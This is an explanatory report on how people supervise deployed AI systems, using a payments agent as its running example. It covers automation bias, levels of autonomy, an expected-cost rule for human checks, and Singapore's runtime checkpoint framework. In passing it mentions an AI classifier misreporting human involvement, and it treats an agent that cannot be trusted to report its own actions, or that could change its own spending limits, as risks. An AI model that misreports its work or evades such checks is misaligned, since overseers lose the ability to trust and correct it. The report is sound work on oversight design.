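# Human Supervision of AI Systems in Use: How Much Operators Should Check and What They Need to See

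## What it means to supervise an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means deliberately monitoring the system in use and intervening when something goes wrong, to make harm less likely and less severe. Radiologists do this with software that reads scans, hiring managers with software that scores job applicants, and people with diabetes with the pumps that adjust their insulin. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. Psychologists and engineers encountered most of the difficulties before modern AI, in cockpits, nuclear power stations and factories, where machines did the routine work and people had to watch for exceptions. The *operator* is the person responsible for monitoring the system and intervening.

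*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, defines oversight more strictly than most. An organisation must name the people responsible, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd output does not count. Several people often share the work, with one watching single outputs, another reviewing borderline cases and a developer studying the system's behaviour over months. They can intervene by stopping the system, correcting an output, passing a decision upwards or retraining the model. The paper judges oversight by how much harm it prevents, so signing off every output has no value if the wrong outputs still go through.

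Supervision can demand more or less of the operator. In the least demanding arrangement, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. It is harder to notice a wrong output that looks like all the others. It is harder still for the person and machine together to do better than either would alone, because the operator must also leave correct outputs unchanged.

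*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the 2025 seminar in Germany from which this framework grew, lists four things an overseer needs: access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An operator can be present without having all four.

### Two layers, three kinds of oversight

Gaube and colleagues separate the work that an AI system does from the work of overseeing it. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The *task layer* consists of everything involved in making the diagnosis: the tool, which highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage; the radiologists or emergency doctors who read the scan and decide on treatment; and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. In the *oversight layer* that surrounds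 it, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a change in the tool's performance over time), and software records diagnoses or flags possible mistakes. This layer also includes the time the hospital sets aside for reviewing the tool's output, the channels between front-line and senior radiologists, and the split of responsibilities between the senior radiologist and the safety officer.

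The layers describe roles, and one person can have a role in each. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is doing the task. When she overrides a false flag and reports that she has seen several like it, she is doing oversight, and both take time from the same working day.

Within the oversight layer, Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of oversight, which differ in what people see and what they can change.

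| Kind | Who does it in the CT example | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | One patient's scan with the tool's flags, highlighted regions and confidence scores, during the shift | That patient's result: override or ignore the output, look again, get a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Patterns over many cases, reviewed weekly or monthly or after an incident: alert rates, clusters of overrides, shifts after an update | The tool and its surroundings: retrain it, redesign its alerts, change protocols or training, suspend its use |
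| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | The permission to use it: order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Each kind of supervision misses some problems. If the tool misses slightly more bleeds in one group of patients than in another, a radiologist who checks scans one at a time has almost no chance of noticing, because the pattern appears only in the totals. But totals can hide a single serious error among thousands of good results, and they usually arrive too late to help the patient concerned. So the people doing each kind of supervision depend on reports from the others. The radiologist cannot retrain the tool, and the safety team learns about many of its mistakes only because she writes them down.

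The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on real-time supervision because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. That justifies giving real-time supervision priority, but not leaving out the other two kinds, which are the only ways to fix a tool that keeps making the same mistake.

### Oversight and control

Regulations and standards often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. Control is operational and acts before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Examples are a spending cap in the software and a requirement that a person give genuine approval before an action goes ahead. Oversight mostly reviews what the system did or works at the level of policy. It helps people detect and repair problems and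 gives them a reason to do better next time. The paper uses *supervision* to mean control and oversight together.

Oversight can prevent harm only if the overseer has some control over the system. An anomaly detector that alerts an engineer, for example, prevents no harm unless the engineer can stop the system.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the distinction between oversight and control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the machines are one system and the inspector is another, the inspector oversees production and removes its mistakes afterwards. If they all belong to a single system, the same inspector, doing the same work, is part of the control that keeps bad products in the factory. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, but under either label they want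 management to state what the supervision is for and how it achieves that.

Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, the inspector is doing oversight either way. This wider definition is more useful for questions about staffing, screens and alerts, because the inspector's daily work looks the same under both descriptions. The narrower distinction still helps in evaluating a proposed safeguard, because it separates safeguards that prevent harm from those that find it later. Finding harm later can be enough when the action can be reversed, as when a bank catches fraud after the money has moved and reverses the transaction. When the action can't be reversed, a later review may protect other people but can't help the person already harmed.

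### What happens to people who watch machines

Three terms from human-factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, describe the operator's side.

*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The definition comes from Endsley (1995), quoted in *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, a review of the idea in maternity care. An accounts clerk has situation awareness if she sees that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday, understands that this may be fraud, and anticipates that the money will be out of reach by evening.

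*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result: people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had simulated the tool, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong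 in 30% of cases, so the exact figures do not carry over to a working clinic. The finding that experience reduced the effect without removing it is more likely to hold.

The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began studying it in 1943 because British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that he found detection was clearly worse after the first half hour. A break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, say that researchers still disagree about what causes the decline, though there is little disagreement that it occurs.

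### Two ways to fail

Supervision can fail because nobody sees the problem, or because the person who sees it cannot act. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Supervision can also fail when someone has full authority to act but is not watching, as in the 2018 Tempe crash (see "Intervening in time and keeping the skill to intervene").

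The opposite failure is that people receive more than they can examine. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is supposed to judge whether each applicant's AI score is fit to use. They expect the manager to miss some bad scores because there are many applicants and little time. Langer and colleagues see the same danger for a person who remotely oversees a fleet of driverless cars and may get several requests at once. A San Francisco blackout caused roughly this situation (see "How many AI systems one person can supervise").

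The usual remedy for the first failure is to add another check, which can cause the second. For example, suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to read invoices and propose supplier payments. In an eight-hour day it proposes 1,000 payments. Ten are wrong because of errors such as a duplicate, a misplaced decimal point, or an account number that a fraudster has swapped in. At a glance, these ten look just like the 990 correct ones.

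At first the agent sends payments without approval, and the company learns of an error only when a supplier complains. So the company adds an approval request to every payment, which makes the agent wait until a person allows the action, and gives the job to one operator. With a thousand payments in an eight-hour day, an operator who takes no breaks has 28.8 seconds for each one. A proper check compares the invoice with the order and the account number with the supplier's file. If that takes three minutes, a thousand checks take 50 hours, which is a full day's work for more than six people.

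The operator now has to choose between checking some payments properly and glancing at all of them, or she will drift into one or the other. If she checks properly, she gets through 160 payments, and the other 840 wait or go out unchecked. If the 160 are a random sample, they contain on average 1.6 of the ten errors.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure, coverage × detection × remediation. Coverage is the share of payments that someone checks, detection is the share of errors in those payments that the person notices, and remediation is the share of noticed errors that the company can correct. Stopping a payment before it leaves fully corrects the error, so remediation is 1. If careful checks cover 16% of payments and catch nine errors in ten, the result is 0.16 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.144, or 1.44 of the ten daily errors stopped. If the operator instead glances at every payment, coverage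 rises to 1, and she stops more errors as long as she notices more than 14.4% of them. She may well do so, since an error such as a misplaced decimal point can be spotted without a three-minute check. But the company won't know her detection rate unless it measures it. At a rate of 20%, eight wrong payments would still go out every day with her approval.

There are reasons to expect the rate to fall as the day goes on. Ninety-nine requests in a hundred should be approved, and a wrong payment appears only once every 48 minutes on average, so the operator may be well past Mackworth's half hour before she sees one. Reading invoices is more active than watching a dial, so the laboratory result probably applies only in part. The operator may also come to trust the agent because it has been right nearly all morning, as readers came to trust the simulated mammography tool.

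If every safeguard ends in a request to the same person, adding safeguards takes up more of that person's eight-hour day. Gaube and colleagues describe this in air traffic control, where automatic conflict alerts relieve controllers of some scanning but leave them to work out why an alert went off and whether it is false. A second approver would add another eight hours of working time, but perhaps less than that in extra checking. In the hiring case, writing down who did what exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A company that hires a second person to approve payments therefore has to decide which of the two is responsible for which payments.

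## Levels of supervision and how people move between them

The payments company has now tried both extremes, no approval and approval of every payment. The *level of supervision* is how much of the deciding, checking and acting an organisation reserves for people. Engineers have been ranking these levels since the 1970s. Most of their scales measure how much the machine does, so a higher number usually means less supervision.

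### What each scale measures

Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. They designed it for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of AI agents that companies build for their own use. The scale has ten levels and describes one decision at a time. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successive levels above that, the computer lists options, narrows them down, and recommends one. Around the middle, it acts on its recommendation if the person approves, and one level higher it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. Near the top, it acts and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without involving anyone.

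A single level of automation poorly describes software that makes a diagnosis alone but leaves the choice of treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The diagnostic software would have a high level for analysis and a low level for choosing an action.

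The usual scale for road vehicles is SAE J3016, which has six levels, from 0 to 5, and divides the work of driving between the driver and the car. The most important step for supervision is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 drivers may look away but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, made much the same distinction. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to attend to the road, while drivers of highly automated cars can turn to something else. With both systems, drivers who did so lost situation awareness.

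In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the SAE levels exclude automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in a car's speed or steering.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has four levels for AI in aviation, based on the relationship between the system and the person using it. Level 0 covers information that involves no decision. Level 1 systems enhance what a person can do. Level 2 systems take decisions automatically under human oversight, which EASA calls human-AI teaming. The proposed third issue of its guidance extends to Level 3, "advanced automation", where EASA expects the person to be present only remotely or not at all.

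Elsewhere, people mostly describe supervision in terms of a loop. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines the usual terms for power grids, water supply and other critical infrastructure. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it or take control. With a *human out of the loop*, the system runs within preset limits without human involvement, as when software balances the load on a grid within milliseconds. A *human in command* sets the goals, the limits and the conditions for escalating a problem. This role is more a separate job than a fourth level, since someone has to set limits under any of the other three.

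*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a five-level scale specifically for AI agents, based on the role left to the user. It illustrates every level with the same request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

- Level 1, *operator*: the user plans the research and does it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
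- Level 2, *collaborator*: both edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, *consultant*: the agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, *approver*: the agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login screen or an action that needs a signature.
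- Level 5, *observer*: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Their "operator" does the work with an agent's help, which is nearly the opposite of the operator who monitors the payments agent. Other labels conflict too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that presents several such scales side by side, includes one from 2023 on which Level 2 is "AI as a consultant", an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human. A contract that specifies "Level 3" or "a consultant role" therefore means very little unless it also names the scale.

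Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose, separate from how capable the agent is and from its *agency*, the range of actions open to it. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The payments company can therefore reduce risk either by making the agent ask more often or by taking tools away from it.

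### The payments agent on three scales

Suppose the company considers four arrangements for its 1,000 daily payments. The placements below apply the definitions above to each of them.

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | Loop | Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent waits for approval of every payment | 5: acts if the person approves | In the loop | 4: approver |
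| The agent holds each payment for an hour, then sends it unless the operator objects | 6: acts unless the person vetoes | On the loop | Between 4 and 5 |
| The agent sends small payments and waits for approval of large ones | 7 or higher for small payments, 5 for large | On or out of the loop for small payments, in the loop for large | 4: approver |
| The agent sends everything, and the operator reads the log and can shut it down | 7 or higher | On the loop, if she can stop it in time | 5: observer |

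The scales differ most on the company's current arrangement, in which an operator approves every payment. In human-in-the-loop terminology, this is the strictest supervision short of doing the work by hand. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts it in the middle. Feng and colleagues' scale puts it one step below full autonomy, because the agent reads the invoice and picks the amount and the account, and the operator only approves the payment.

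That last placement is debatable, because Feng and colleagues also write that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. But their Level 4 includes signing off consequential actions, and every payment is consequential, so Level 4 fits better. The payments operator is hard to place because the levels combine how often a person has to act with how much of the thinking she does, and she acts a thousand times a day while doing hardly any of the thinking.

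Level 4 also covers both asking about every payment and asking only about large ones, although the workloads are very different. If 900 of the 1,000 payments are small, asking only about the large ones cuts the three-minute checks from 50 hours to five, which one person can do in a day. Feng and colleagues' scale is therefore a poor guide to staffing, although it describes well what kind of attention the job will get.

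The hour's delay doesn't fit any level on their scale. An approver has to act before a payment can leave, and an observer can only shut the whole agent down, while this operator can stop a single payment. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the delay is level 6, one above approval. Each day there are 840 payments that the operator has no time to check properly. At level 5 they would pile up waiting for her approval, while at level 6 they would go out when the hour ended. Before choosing between the two levels, the company should decide what it wants to happen to payments that nobody has checked.

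### What happens when the machine does more

Experiments can test whether these differences affect how well people perform. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the pattern they expect as the degree of automation (DOA) rises. More automation improves results and lightens the person's work while the machine functions, but it makes results worse when the machine fails, because the person has lost track of the situation. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

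Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which pooled the results of 18 experiments. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and again by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposed) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 for routine performance, over 16 experiments. It was −0.34, over nine experiments, for performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Because the method uses ranks, it shows how consistently performance rose or fell with more automation, but not by how much.

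The most striking result concerned the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments where automation crossed that boundary, the figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is suggestive at best, because it appears to rest on only the two experiments that tested people after a breakdown. Still, it fits a plausible explanation of the failures: a person who has to choose the action herself must first understand the situation. If the payments agent only marked mismatches between invoices and orders, the operator would have to work out what to pay. The agent instead proposes a finished payment, so it has already crossed the boundary into choosing the action.

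The company also has more to fear from ten wrong payments among a thousand than from a complete breakdown. If the agent stopped working, everyone would notice and the accounts staff would pay invoices by hand, slowly. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice without noticing as a failure of situation awareness, for which the evidence was weaker. The average over 11 experiments was −0.29, but four found no effect and two found that awareness improved with more automation.

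Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled people doing real work. In a 2018 article, they noted that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. When they looked at those four separately, the pattern largely disappeared. More automation helped airline pilots with routine work, hindered military personnel who were working outside their expertise, and made no difference in the other two experiments. Only one of the four, which used air traffic controllers, tested performance after a breakdown, and it showed no effect.

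Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose as the automation did more. Workload did not fall, and the crews handled failures no worse.

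Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure in the plant, a valve that did not close, rather than a failure of the automation. The procedure system, whose level of automation the experiment varied, worked throughout. A working system might well help people deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, which trained operators know anyway, rather than what the readings currently were. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could easily have missed a real difference. The crews did report feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

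The objection about the valve is hard to answer. At the payments company the agent itself fails, and the nuclear experiment has no bearing on that case. But the reply does not show that the student experiments apply to experienced accounts clerks, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. The company can reasonably expect that an operator who only approves finished proposals will understand them less well than one who prepares payments herself. To find out how much less, it would have to measure the difference, for example by slipping known errors into the approving operator's queue.

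### How people change the level themselves

A company chooses a level of supervision when it introduces a system, but users may then move to another. The largest body of evidence on this for AI agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, Claude Code waits for approval of each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran entirely on automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

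Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the increase to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In older terms, they move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

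The explanation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful watching than it looks. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the shift may be people changing a default they dislike. The people who became experienced users may also have differed from the others from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five sessions a day.

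In about a third of interruptions (32%), the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already got enough help. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many wrong actions went through without an interruption. Similarly, users approved 93% of requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, but whether that rate is good or bad depends on how many requests deserved approval (see "Alerts and approval requests").

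The agent also changes the level of supervision when it stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may be asking needless questions or asking at the wrong moments. These stops also help only when the agent registers some uncertainty, so a payments agent that has confidently misread a decimal point will not ask about it.

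Anthropic found a related pattern in the *tool calls* (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that customers built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions sampled appeared irreversible.

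All these figures come from a single provider. Claude itself classified complexity, risk and human involvement, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Their checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. The Claude Code results are almost all about software, where people can test the code before anyone depends on it.

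That matters for the advice Anthropic draws from the study, which is that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the 28.8 seconds available for each payment also support it. It recommends instead making sure that people can intervene when it counts. A programmer can usually undo the damage after interrupting Claude Code a minute late, but a payments operator who notices a fraudster's account number that late may have lost the money. Moving her from approving to watching makes sense only if the company also holds the payments long enough for her to stop one.

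A company could test how much supervision an agent needs instead of letting the level drift. Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, which sets the level by the least help the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions. If that is not enough, the user also gives advice, and the help keeps increasing until the agent reaches the target.

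The proposal fits poorly with the paper's claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because an agent that passes the test without help counts as Level 5 regardless of how its developers meant people to use it. The standby user also knows she is in a test and sees a limited number of tasks, so she may catch errors that she would miss among a thousand payments. The result is better read as the least supervision the agent could need under good conditions. The paper also proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, with renewal whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change (see "Approving changes to AI systems already in use").

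### One level for a whole system

Practitioners have often found that complex systems do not have a single level, although everything so far has assumed that the payments agent does. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their cockpit policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, and the possible combinations do not fall into a single order from less to more automation. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker who had reviewed two of the scales asked if anyone found them useful, and nobody did.

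Organisations that use AI to write software have a similar problem. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Two of the researchers had earlier published a five-level scale, but the group came to think that a single scale hid more than it showed. They replaced it with eight scales of five levels each, covering among other things the agent's authority, the organisation's checks, its ability to trace what happened, and the role of people in oversight. A higher level is not necessarily better. The researchers hypothesise that the levels need to fit one another, because an agent with more authority than the checks can support is dangerous and one with less causes needless delay. They have not yet tested this on data.

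The objection is right for the payments agent. Reading invoices needs no approval, because a misread invoice does no harm until someone pays it. Sending money may need approval. Changing the bank details in a supplier's file probably needs a person to phone the supplier. A single averaged level would describe none of these actions. Sharma and Pursiainen expect the same in critical infrastructure, where one system may run in several modes at once. The remedy is to set a level for each kind of action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) contains such a scheme. It records what an agent may take part in separately from how independently it may act. Under its rules, the payments agent could be allowed to suggest a change of bank details but not make one, and to send small payments alone within a fixed limit.

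This is more complicated, and Jamieson and Skraaning warn that as the scales multiply, researchers end up describing each system individually and lose the general predictions that made levels attractive to designers. A single level is still useful as a ceiling. A finance director who will never read a table of permissions can insist that no part of the agent goes beyond Level 4.

The company also cannot set the level of supervision for each action separately, because one action may make the check on another ineffective. Suppose the company lets the agent update the supplier's file without approval, since an update moves no money. A fraudster emails new bank details, the agent enters them, and an invoice arrives with the same account number. The operator checks the invoice against the file, sees that the account numbers match, and approves the payment.

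## Choosing which actions a person must check

To set a level for each kind of action, the payments company has to decide which actions are worth a person's time. It can compare the time a check takes with the harm the check is likely to prevent.

### The expected-cost rule

Take a single payment that the agent proposes. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is wrong, and *h* the harm that the company avoids if someone catches the error before the money leaves. If nobody checks, the company loses p × h on average. If the operator checks, she notices an error with probability *d*, her detection rate, and misses it with probability 1 − d. The company then loses p × (1 − d) × h on average, and it also pays *c*, the cost of the check. Checking is cheaper than not checking when

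c + p × (1 − d) × h < p × h

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × h from both sides leaves

p × d × h > c

The harm h often differs from the size of the payment. If the agent pays a regular supplier $5,000 twice, the supplier will probably return the second payment, and the company loses a little staff time. If the $5,000 goes to a fraudster, the company may lose all of it. The cost c includes the operator's time and any trouble caused by delaying a payment or stopping a correct one.

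With ten wrong payments in a thousand, p is 1%. If delay costs nothing, c is $2, the cost of a three-minute check by someone whose time costs $40 an hour. Suppose checks catch 70% of errors, so d is 0.7, which is less optimistic than the nine in ten assumed earlier for careful checks. (The company would have to measure d; see "Legal requirements for human oversight and tests of whether it works".) Checking then pays if 0.01 × 0.7 × h is more than $2, which means an error would have to cost more than about $286. If each delay also lost the company $1 in early-payment discounts, c would be $3 and the threshold about $429.

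If d falls to 0.3, perhaps because the operator is tired, the threshold rises to about $667. For an error that would cost $500, a check used to save $3.50 on average and now saves $1.50, which is less than the $2 it costs. By this arithmetic, the worse the operator is at spotting errors, the fewer payments she should check. But simply stopping the checks would leave the $500 errors in place, so the company would usually do better to find out why she misses so many and change the check.

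The rule also treats each payment separately, so it leaves out how an extra check affects the operator's attention to all the others. With 160 careful checks a day, she catches 160 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 1.12 errors on average. If her manager doubles the number to 320, she has 90 seconds for each, and if her detection rate drops to 0.3 as a result, she catches only 0.96.

She may also not have time to check every payment worth checking. If 400 payments a day are above the threshold and she can check only 160, she should start with those for which p × d × h is highest. But each of the other 240 is also worth more than $2 to check, so the company would save money by hiring someone else to check them, provided there are enough to fill that person's day.

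### Rare errors with very large costs

The rule works best for errors that happen often enough to be counted and cause losses the company can absorb. Suppose instead that an ordinary-looking $300 payment to a company under sanctions would bring a $20 million fine, enough to bankrupt the payments company that sent it.

If the chance of such a payment is one in a million, checking is worth 0.000001 × 0.7 × $20 million = $14 a payment, seven times what it costs. If the chance is one in 100 million, checking is worth 14 cents. The company cannot tell from its own records which of these is right. It makes about 250,000 payments a year, and a year without a case shows only, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below about 12 in a million. (The usual approximation for this limit is three divided by the number of trials.) At 12 in a million, a check would be worth $168.

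The detection rate of 0.7 is doubtful here too. An operator who compares invoices with orders has no particular reason to notice that a supplier is on a sanctions list, and she may never have seen such a case.

A more serious problem is that the rule relies on averages, so it gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million the same weight as a certain loss of $20. A company can absorb repeated $20 losses, but losing $20 million could bankrupt it, leaving no later decisions over which the loss could average out. The company could use a larger h to account for this, but the figure it chose would then determine the answer.

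For harm of this kind, it makes more sense to block the action in software, which requires no estimate of p and no alert operator. King Yew C, a private individual who responded to a report on the Financial Stability Board's website, suggests writing an agent's authority as limits that a system can test before each action. These include caps on spending per transaction and in total over a period, a list of what the agent may do and with whom, an expiry date, and a threshold above which a person must approve again. The cap on the total matters because an agent can lose a great deal of money through a thousand payments that are each below the single-payment limit.

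### From the rule to tiers

A company can sort actions into tiers by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon the harm would occur. This is more practical than estimating p and h for every payment, which no company will do.

| Tier | When it fits | Examples for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Act and log | An error does almost no harm by itself | Reading an invoice, drafting a payment |
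| Act with undo | An error does moderate harm, and someone can reverse it in time | Medium-sized payments to established suppliers, held for an hour before they leave |
| Check a random sample | Single errors cost too little to justify checking every action, but there are many actions | Small payments to established suppliers |
| Require approval | An error does serious harm quickly and is hard to reverse | Large payments, any change to a supplier's bank details |
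| Forbid | The company could not survive an error, or has no reason to allow the action | Payments to companies under sanctions, changes to the agent's own spending limits |

Being able to undo an action helps only if somebody notices the error in time. Delaying a payment by an hour, for example, achieves nothing if nobody looks at it during that hour. So this tier needs some source of warnings, such as software that flags a payment that is twice the supplier's usual amount.

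Harm can also come too quickly for a person to approve an action first, as in the split-second balancing of a power grid. Sharma and Pursiainen rely on safeguards in the design for this balancing because people are too slow. They require approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network, where an error could do major harm. Most supplier payments can wait an hour, so the payments company has more choice than a grid operator about which actions a person must approve.

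The right size for the approval tier depends on the agent's work. Anthropic found that 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, so the tier can probably be small for many agents, though an agent whose main job is sending money will need more approvals than most. Keeping the tier small can also save money. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of MongoDB, a database company that sells software to banks, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, against 20 to 25% for the AI model's use. Pan would concentrate human review on cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients. He accepts that a check may be necessary for audit or accountability even if it rarely changes anything, a benefit that the expected-cost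 rule leaves out.

Suppose each of the 900 small payments could cost the company at most $200 if wrong. Checking one is then worth at most 0.01 × 0.7 × $200 = $1.40, so checking them all would waste money. Checking only the 100 larger payments takes five hours, which leaves the operator three hours.

### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a detailed scheme of this kind, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution.

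The checkpoint has four components. The first confirms which agent is acting and what it is authorized to do. A repository holds the institution's rules, such as spending limits. A *disposition engine* compares the proposed action with those rules and determines whether it goes ahead, goes ahead with a flag for later review, waits for a person's approval, or is refused. An audit log records the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome. At the payments company, a small payment to a known supplier would go ahead, a large one would wait for approval, and one to a company under sanctions would be refused.

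Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. An institution can build the agent to produce a record for the checkpoint before each action, or it can put a gateway in front of its systems to intercept the agent's requests. The gateway looks safer for an agent the institution does not fully trust, because it does not rely on the agent to report what it is about to do. An IMF note on agents in payments also lists separating decisions from execution among emerging safeguards, along with tiered human review.

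A checkpoint of this kind catches only the actions that the rules in its repository flag. For example, it would let through a small payment to a fraudster whose account number is already in the supplier's file. Institutions still have to choose the thresholds, and the expected-cost rule is one way to do so.

SAFR is voluntary, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS published its expectations separately on 7 October 2026, in guidelines that cover every financial institution and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that some sections apply from 7 October 2027 and the rest from 7 October 2028, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

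Under the guidelines, institutions grade each use of AI by factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stronger controls. SAFR sorts individual actions, which suits the payments agent better than one grade for the whole use.

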